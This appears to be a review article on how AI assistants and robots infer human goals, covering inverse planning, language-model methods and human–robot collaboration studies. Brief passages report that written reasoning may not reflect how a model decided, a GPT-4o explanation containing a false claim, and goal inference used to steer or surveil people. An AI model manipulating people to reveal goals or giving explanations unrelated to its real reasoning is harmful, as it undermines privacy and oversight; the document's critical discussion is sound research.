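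Their method extends SIPS, the algorithm for agents that plan a little at a time. After each action, a proposer looks at what the agent has built and suggests words that would complete it. A planner then works out how well each suggestion explains everything the agent has done. Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", and the proposer suggests "pink". The agent then puts "t" on top of the "p". "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but an agent that wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the "p", so the algorithm drops the word.

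In simplified form, the weight of a newly suggested goal is

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(o \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $Q(g)$ is the probability that the proposer suggests $g$. Dividing by it stops the proposer's habits from counting as evidence. Suppose the salt is in cell 5 of the corridor, the plates are in cell 6, and the partner has taken two steps right from cell 3. Those steps are equally probable under both goals. If the proposer suggests the plates four times in five, then ten suggestions will contain about eight for the plates and two for the salt. The eight are each divided by 0.8 and the two by 0.2, so with equal priors both goals end up with the same total weight.

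The researchers compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people, using a score that equals 1 when the model and the people spread their guesses identically. The method scored 0.35, against 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposer without a planner. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The differences between models are small, but the best version kept only two guesses at a time, while exact inference had to track hundreds. The planner helped most in scenes like the "pink" example, where the obvious completion made no sense as a plan.

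The proposer here was a small statistical model that predicts each letter from the few before it. That is enough for words, but an observer in a kitchen would need to know that people who boil water often then make tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting such knowledge from large language models. Even then, a planner can only test the goals that the proposer generates, and the proposer may never generate an unusual one.

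### Describing the task to a planner

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as a translator. In its test stories, Alice is on a game show, trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes through locked doors. GPT-3.5 turns the sentences into code that describes the layout, the rules and Alice's actions. Another program generates a map that fits the code, and a planner finds the shortest routes on it. NIPE then uses a Boltzmann policy and Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over which trophy she wants.

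In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. NIPE's prior for each trophy is inversely proportional to its distance, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. Alice then walks four steps south, past the silver, so NIPE now favours the bronze, as people do. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, both favoured the silver.

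Over 18 stories, NIPE's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worst on stories with the unusual rule that a key opens any door except one of its own colour. These models date from March 2023 and were not told to reason before answering, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. The more lasting result is that GPT-3.5 could translate well enough for a planner, even though it was nearly useless at guessing goals itself.

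The translation still took some human work. The researchers put two or three worked examples in each prompt, discarded code that failed their checks, and wrote the program that draws the maps. Code that passes every check can still describe the situation incorrectly. For example, if the translator leaves out the corridor's closed gate, the planner will compute a precise answer for a corridor without a gate.

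### Building a model of the agent

NIPE's designers decided in advance what to include in the model of Alice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave that decision to the program. AutoToM answers questions about what someone in a story wants, believes or will do. It starts with a small Bayesian network containing only the mental variables that seem necessary. A language model suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and AutoToM combines these by Bayes' rule. It then scores the network by

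$$U = -H - \alpha n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, $n$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is a small cost for each. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or includes an earlier moment in the story.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey sneaks in and nibbles them, and Kavya starts arranging the bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial network contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. These variables don't determine whether she saw the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging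 roses that she knows are damaged.

AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five sets of test questions when GPT-4o supplied the probabilities, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4. Networks that the researchers specified by hand did only slightly better, at 82.7. The gain was largest on a test with very long descriptions, where AutoToM scored 75.5 per cent and GPT-4o 44.0. On a test with short stories like Kavya's, the gap was less than five points, and Gemini 2.0 Pro nearly matched AutoToM without added structure. A stronger model might close more of the gap.

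The score $U$ is higher when an answer is more certain, even if the answer is wrong, so one bad probability can make a wrong answer look certain and end the search. The researchers report that the language model sometimes estimates likelihoods badly when several hypotheses are similar, and that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable.

### Which of these is generative?

NIPE is generative in the sense used here, since a planner produces the routes that each goal would lead to. The method that suggests words is also generative, whatever kind of model makes the suggestions. AutoToM is harder to classify because it has no stored table but doesn't produce any behaviour either. When it needs the probability that Kavya would arrange the roses, given her goal and belief, it gets a number from the language model. In the corridor, this could work well after the tomatoes and the plates change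 places, as long as the description mentions the swap. With the gate closed, the result would depend on whether the language model accounted for the detour.

A direct guess involves no explicit likelihoods at all, so it is discriminative rather than generative.

An observer can still check such a guess by asking the language model what someone with that goal would do. If the answer doesn't match what the partner did, the guess is suspect. A match is weaker evidence, because different goals can lead to the same action. With the gate closed, a partner who wants the plates would step right, but so would one who wants the tomatoes. The observer finds this out only by asking about the tomatoes too. Asking about every goal amounts to inverse planning with a language model as the planner. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a robot that works this way, described in *Structured LLM Reasoning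 for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes a similar consistency check. If a model infers from someone's choice of screening that they like action films, it should also predict that a person with that taste and the same beliefs would make that choice. A model can pass even if its inference is wrong. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2025), that GPT-4o's success on social tasks probably doesn't come from a causal model of other minds. That conclusion covers only one, now old, model, but anyone can run the same check on a newer one.

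### Direct guesses against a planning method

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested direct guessing on 1,879 problems from four standard planning tasks. Each prompt contained a formal description of the task, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The models had to score every goal, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain their reasoning.

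The baseline was a method based on landmarks, here meaning actions that every plan for a goal must include. A program estimates each goal's landmarks from the task description. The recogniser then favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. An answer counted as correct if the goals it named included the true one.

| Recogniser | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 50% seen | Correct, all seen | Goals named, 10% seen | Time, 50% seen |
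|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 | 3 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 | 110 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 | 17 s |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 | 10 s |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 623 s |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method early on because it names almost five goals at a time, out of an average of 14 or 15. If credit for a correct answer is divided by the number of goals named, the landmark method leads by 39 per cent to 28 when a tenth of the actions are available, and by 64 to 54 at the halfway point. GPT-OSS-20B leads only when all the actions are available, by 94 to 89.

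Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, did much worse than GPT-OSS. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well they integrate new evidence. The amount of reasoning each model did before answering probably mattered too. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, many of which were used to list the goals with their scores and write the explanation. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so any reasoning done in the explanation came too late to affect the scores. The researchers leave open whether reversing the order would help.

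The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing. A sequence with gaps can look impossible, for instance when an agent puts down a block that it never picked up. Qwen sometimes refused to answer for this reason, and in one problem GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score. GPT-5.4 was 55 per cent accurate when given 70 per cent of the actions and 79 per cent accurate when given all of them. This fits the explanation, although seeing more actions should help anyway. The test shows that direct guessing can come close to a planning method when a model reasons at length, but it is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do with a clearer prompt.

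### Using the inference

A teammate has to act on its guess, and language models haven't always done so. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could explain that two players who prefer different concerts should take turns choosing, but didn't take turns when it played the game. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), agents based on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o delivered supplies to a simulated city. Prompting them to predict their teammates' actions sometimes helped the stronger models, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse.

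Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make somebody wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, a model could let them see it there, send them away and then remove it. A teammate needs a similar skill, for instance to make sure that a partner has noticed the closed gate, though this isn't intention recognition.

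GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, although its results varied more from one setting to another. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer the questions as when it had to perform the task. They found no significant difference for GPT-5, so the gap between answering and acting isn't a fixed property of language models.

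Language models can still fail to act on what they infer about a partner. *ToMAS* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can report a partner's beliefs and yet score 0 per cent on the hardest tasks in a simulated household that require them to use those beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) lists several tests of the step from inference to action, including EnactToM, which measures both what a model infers about its partner and whether the task gets done.

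*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game, in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. A baker and a sailor, for example, might see "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If they know each other's professions, "salt" is a sensible choice because it relates to both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, the researchers expect them to choose "time", which relates to neither.

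Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models, nearly all of them small, scored only 20 to 30 per cent when one player knew more than the other. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it also wrote the word lists. The third situation is also less clear than the researchers suggest. A baker who knows nothing about the other player can see that "anchor" and "time" are both unrelated to baking, but has little way to tell which is the neutral word except that "time" is a common word.

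### Speed and trust

Structured inference takes time because it splits one question into many. AutoToM calls the language model repeatedly for a single answer, and it would use 53 per cent more tokens if it didn't discard unlikely hypotheses early. But a good direct guess can be slow too. GPT-OSS took nearly two minutes per problem on an ordinary graphics card, so an observer that ran it after each of 20 actions would need more than half an hour. Better hardware would reduce this greatly, but the landmark method already needs only about three seconds.

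With a planner, a person can check why one goal ranked below another, for example because the partner's route to it was two steps longer than necessary. When a language model guesses the goal directly, the explanation it gives may have little to do with how it reached the guess. One of GPT-4o's explanations in Gusmão and colleagues' test included the claim that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, although several did.

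Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can settle on a decision before the text states it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points as it reasoned about its next move in a small maze, and forced it to choose. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text stated a decision, the choice had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before. The experiment tested the model's own moves rather than its guesses about a partner's goal, but it is a reason for caution in treating written reasoning as a record of how the model reached a guess.

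A teammate also needs to know how far to trust a guess. When a well-calibrated recogniser gives goals a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them are right. Gusmão and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in all the language models when they had seen few actions. In one problem, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, and then committed to a wrong one. These are individual cases and don't measure calibration. A planner's probabilities can also be badly calibrated if the designer chooses the wrong β, but the designer can adjust that number. AutoToM has no such number, because its likelihoods come from the language model.

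One compromise is to let a language model shortlist the goals and a planner choose among them. With Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, an observer with 14 or 15 candidate goals solves about 29 planning problems. If the planner considered only the five or so goals that GPT-OSS named after seeing a tenth of the actions, it would solve about ten. But in a third of the recognition problems, the true goal wasn't on that shortlist, so the planner couldn't choose it.

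## What does intention recognition add when people work with AI?

An assistant that recognises a person's goal still has to choose a useful action, and a better guess about the goal doesn't always lead to better help. If every dish a cook might be making needs a pot of boiling water, a robot can boil the water without knowing which dish it is. So when a study finds that an assistant helped, the benefit may have come from goal inference, good planning or the assistant's ability to talk.

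### Interpreting a request

"Can you pass me the red key?" doesn't identify a key if there are three red ones in the room. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that interprets such requests by working out which key would help. CLIPS models the person as having a plan for both of them, carrying out their own part, and sometimes mentioning a few of the planned actions.

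For each possible goal, a planner computes a joint plan. A language model then estimates how probable the person's words would be as a way of expressing some of the actions in that plan. In simplified form, the posterior is

$$P(g \mid o) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)\,P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the joint plan for goal $g$, $a_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, $u_t$ is what they say, if anything, and $o$ stands for all the actions and words so far.

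The assistant leaves its own actions out of this product. Bayesian Delegation includes them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that has stood still so far might then treat its own inaction as evidence that the person wants something that requires no help.

Suppose the partner in cell 3 of the corridor has a closed gate on either side, and only the assistant can open them. The partner steps left and says, "Can you open the gate?" The words are equally probable whether the partner wants the tomatoes or the plates, because each plan involves opening one gate. But the step left has a likelihood of 0.88 if the partner wants the tomatoes and 0.12 if they want the plates. With equal priors, the probability that "the gate" means the left one is therefore 0.88. An assistant that considered only the words would have to pick a gate at random.

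CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid o)\,C_g(s, a)$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ if the assistant does $a$ next. This rule lets the assistant help before it is sure of the goal. In one problem, a person asked the assistant to unlock a red door, but there were two. CLIPS chose the door that led to both the blue and the green gem.

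The researchers wrote 30 problems set in the doors, keys and gems world they had used to test SIPS, and 25 set in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the assistant has to work out how many to bring. The table compares CLIPS with two versions of it that infer the goal from less evidence, and with an assistant that follows the literal request without inferring a goal. Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS.

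| Method | Probability of true goal, gems | Plan length, gems | Probability of true goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Goal inference from words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Goal inference from actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal request | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

All four assistants could plan, so better planning doesn't explain the differences. In the gem problems, about half of the improvement over the literal assistant came from inferring a goal behind the words, and the rest from also watching what the person did. In the household problems, watching accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

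These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. The researchers designed the problems to include ambiguous and incomplete requests, and the person receiving help was a program that followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. One hundred people took part, but only as judges. Their average judgements of the goal and the best way to help correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 and 0.96 respectively. People may also speak more precisely to a machine. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article from Microsoft, cites research in which people gave AI systems more detailed instructions than they gave human collaborators, because they expected the systems to have weaker judgement.

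### Asking or guessing

CLIPS can't ask which key the person means. It chooses actions by averaging over the possible goals as if it would learn the true one immediately after its next move, so it assigns no value to finding out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding the ability to ask questions as future work.

A cooking robot called BALI does ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a person state a preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and start cooking. The person and the robot take turns. After each of the person's actions, a language model lists dishes that would fit what the person has said and done, and gives each a score. The robot asks a question if

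$$H(g) > C(t)\log n, \qquad H(g) = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, $n$ is the number of dishes on the list, and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

Suppose there are four dishes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 86 per cent of its maximum, so the robot asks a question as soon as $C(t)$ is below 0.86. If one dish has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the robot doesn't ask until $C(t)$ is below 0.42. It picks the question that it expects to reduce the entropy most. For instance, asking "Warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a parfait.

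Ghose and colleagues' robot decides when to ask based only on how uncertain it is, although they describe it as asking only when the expected information outweighs the interruption. The rule doesn't account for how much the robot would learn from an answer or how much a wrong guess would set the team back. In the original corridor, a teammate who has seen one step left has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong about the tomatoes. If a wrong guess wastes six steps, the expected loss is about 0.7 steps, so a question that takes one step isn't worth asking. If a wrong guess wastes 20 steps, the expected loss is about 2.4 steps and the question is worth asking, even though the entropy is the same.

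The main test used 967 simulated meals from 30 recipes that the robot didn't have in advance. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, so Ghose and colleagues counted every extra step as the robot's mistake. The average recipe took 22.7 steps.

| Method | Mistakes per meal | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% |
| Inference from actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% |
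| GOOD, an earlier method that uses only dialogue | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, large language model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

Without asking questions, BALI made eight fewer mistakes per meal than the language model alone, although its top guess was hardly more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from how it chose its actions. It looks a few steps ahead and favours actions that suit several of the likely dishes, and the true dish was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time. Asking about two questions per meal made its top guess much more accurate but prevented less than one further mistake per meal.

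Ghose and colleagues also say that, with questions, the last wrong guess came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through the meal. That is hard to reconcile with the top guess being wrong at more than a fifth of the steps, so the number of mistakes is probably the safer measure.

A stored model did best when the robot knew the 30 recipes. Ghose and colleagues gave one version of BALI a collection of ways to make each dish and trained its goal recogniser on 300,000 example sequences. It made 0.12 mistakes per meal without questions and none with them, compared with 1.92 and 1.64 for a version that knew the recipes but had no stored plans. A descriptive model should do well here, because the list of goals is short and the training examples resemble the behaviour in the test.

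Three people from the research group, who hadn't worked on the project, also cooked with a real robot. One asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients. When another was making a salad, the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. After they answered, it made only one move that they flagged as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. Nobody tried the same meals with another method, so these trials show only that the system can run outside a simulation.

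### Getting better evidence without asking

An observer can sometimes learn more about an agent's goal by moving. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), an observer in a grid can see only a small area in front of it. Another agent is walking to one of three possible goals and ignores the observer. Watching a spot on the way to all three does little to show which goal the agent is heading for. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal, so it can learn even when it sees nothing. If an agent heading for a certain goal should be passing through a doorway by now, an empty doorway is evidence against that goal.

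Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of six set-ups. In the hardest, an observer that always moved towards the agent's most likely position identified the goal 60 per cent of the time. One that planned its movements with a more elaborate tree search did so 30 per cent of the time, and one that looked for the agent and followed it, but used an ordinary goal recogniser, 16 per cent. When both kinds of recogniser received the same observations, the one that could also learn from not seeing the agent did better in every set-up. The improvement therefore came largely from inference, and more sophisticated planning rarely helped. The trials involved no people, who may behave differently if they notice a robot moving around to watch them.

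A robot can also influence what a person does next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points, which are states where people with different goals would act differently. They score a state $s$ by adding up the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals:

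$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(P(a \mid s, g_i),\, P(a \mid s, g_j)\big)$$

$D$ can be any symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, such as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

This helps in the corridor with a closed gate in front of the tomatoes. From cell 3, a partner steps right with probability 0.88 whichever item they want, so $D$ is 0 and the teammate learns nothing about the goal from that step. If the teammate opens the gate first, a partner who wants the tomatoes steps left with probability 0.88 and one who wants the plates with probability 0.12, so $D$ rises to 0.76 and the partner's next step is good evidence of their goal. Opening the gate also shortens the route to the tomatoes, so the teammate can help and find out the goal at the same time.

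The cooking robot in this study does something similar by taking on jobs that many recipes share. If the person may be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both need and leaves the person the steps that differ, such as putting the kale in the bowl or the pan.

In simulation, the average recipe took 18.7 steps, and the robot added only 0.7 steps. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible added 7.0, and a version of the method that ignored earlier actions added 9.5. Bayesian Delegation added 11.0, but the researchers had to adapt it because it was designed for agents who act at the same time and already know the recipe.

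The robot's planner weighs how many recipes an action would suit and how much the action would change the robot's beliefs about the goal. Ghose and colleagues tested each part separately, and both versions did worse than the full method. When the planner considered only the number of recipes, the robot predicted the goal well but wasted steps because it put off the work specific to the dish. When the planner considered only the change in beliefs, the robot wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. So the low number of extra steps reflects cautious action as well as good recognition.

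The real-robot test covered two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. The robot added one step to the first meal and three to the second, while the other methods added seven to ten. The study also assumes that people never make mistakes, change their minds or wait. The assumption about waiting matters because the robot learns from the person's next action, and a real cook can stand back and let the robot carry on.

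### Building something together

Mangalindan and colleagues tested goal inference in a task where neither partner knows the whole goal. A person and a robot build one structure from nine coloured pieces, based on the game La Boca. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their side, and the result has to match both pictures. The robot considers four pictures the person might have. For each one, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they have done. An ordinary program checks that each piece the robot plans to place will fit and have something to rest on.

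Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot in random order. The full system took 5.2 steps on average, and the same system without goal inference took 6.4. A robot trained by reinforcement learning took 10.2. Average trust, measured by a questionnaire, was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the full system, 81.1 after the version without goal inference, and 57.1 after the reinforcement-learning robot.

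The comparison between the first two versions is the fair test of goal inference. The full system did better on both measures, but this was a pilot with five participants, so either difference could be due to chance. The comparison with the third robot is weaker evidence about goal inference, because that robot couldn't use anything the person said. Four of the five people gave up on it in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so 10.2 isn't a normal completion time either.

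The third robot, trained by reinforcement learning, could play the game well. In simulation, two agents of this kind completed the structure every time, in five steps on average, while two agents run by language models succeeded in only six runs out of ten. But a mixed pair never finished within the 15-step limit. The reinforcement-learning agents had trained only with each other, and had presumably come to rely on habits that no other partner shared.

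In a more demanding study, *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the building game Minecraft. It helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, so a neural network predicts which kind of block the finished house will have at each position, and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant used these predictions to plan its moves.

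Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The imitator was a fairly weak comparison, since it was trained on only nine recorded sessions of human help.

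Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement-learning method that had to learn to predict the house and help build it at the same time. Working with a simulated person, it never built more than about 7 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its planning after training. This suggests that learning to predict the goal separately mattered and planning during the game did not, although the two methods also trained differently.

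The simulated person used in training needed both planning and recorded behaviour. Models that only tried to build the house efficiently predicted real people's actions poorly and finished almost the whole house in five minutes. Models that imitated recordings predicted people's actions well but were too slow, completing 41 per cent of the house in ten minutes, while people completed 80 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and completed 75 per cent. As in Wilken and colleagues' kitchen, combining stored and computed behaviour worked better than using either alone.

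### What a wrong guess costs

How much harm unwanted help does depends on how easily the person can undo it. A robot can put an unneeded tomato back on the shelf, but not after blending it. A misplaced Minecraft block takes at least one more action to remove. Yet an assistant that avoids every mistake may be useless. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, most of the blocks that the assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

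A wrong guess can also lead people to act in ways that seem to confirm it, as in the study behind the Office assistant, where users followed the experts' bad advice. CLIPS leaves the assistant's actions out of the calculation, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem, because the person's later actions may still be a response to the help.

These mistakes can be hard to detect because there is often no reliable record of what the person wanted. Molinaro and colleagues point out that documents, messages and meetings are about what a person has already done, while a goal is about what they want to happen next. Asking people afterwards helps, but their goals may have been vague or changed as they worked.

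Steering has a drawback even when the robot guesses correctly, because a robot that takes all the shared jobs also decides which jobs are left for the person. Ghose and colleagues measured steps and guesses but not whether people noticed or minded. They also used critical decision points against an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek between two robots where one of the researchers controlled the hider. The seeker drove the hider towards places where its next move would reveal its plan, and caught it in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than a seeker that only tried to get closer. A method that works on someone who is trying to hide their goal will also work on a colleague who would rather keep theirs private. Molinaro and colleagues have a similar worry about offices, where a record of employees' inferred goals could help an assistant but also help a manager monitor them.

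### Correcting the assistant

In several of these systems, people can correct the assistant by continuing to work. When AssistanceZero built the walls of a house too high, the person broke one extra block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Participants singled out this ability to learn from corrections. In the La Boca study, people could remove a piece or suggest a placement aloud, though the robot could modify or reject the suggestion. BALI's users could add a preference at any time. In the CLIPS experiments, the assistant formed its beliefs about the goal before it started to help and didn't revise them afterwards, so the tests don't show how well it would respond to a correction.

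If the assistant is already too confident about what its partner wants, a direct statement may not correct it. Suppose the partner in the original corridor wants the tomatoes but steps right by mistake, then says, "I want the tomatoes." The assistant allows a 1 per cent chance that it has misheard one item as the other, so the words are 99 times as probable if the partner wants the tomatoes as if they want the plates. With β = 1, the posterior for the tomatoes rises from 0.12 to 0.93. With β = 3, it rises only from 0.0025 to 0.20, so the mistaken step outweighs the statement and the assistant still infers that the partner wants the plates. A designer can avoid this by using a lower β or by letting an explicit correction override the inference.

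Molinaro and colleagues recommend that an assistant show people the goals it has inferred, as suggestions they can edit. It would record which goals came from the person and which were its own guesses, and wouldn't automatically treat a guess like a goal the person had endorsed. It would ask for clarification mainly when different interpretations would lead to very different actions, since having to approve every small change would be a burden.

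Suggested goals can be useful in their own right, because people don't always think of everything they want. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people left out objectives they later recognised as important. But they cite another experiment in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by an AI, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.
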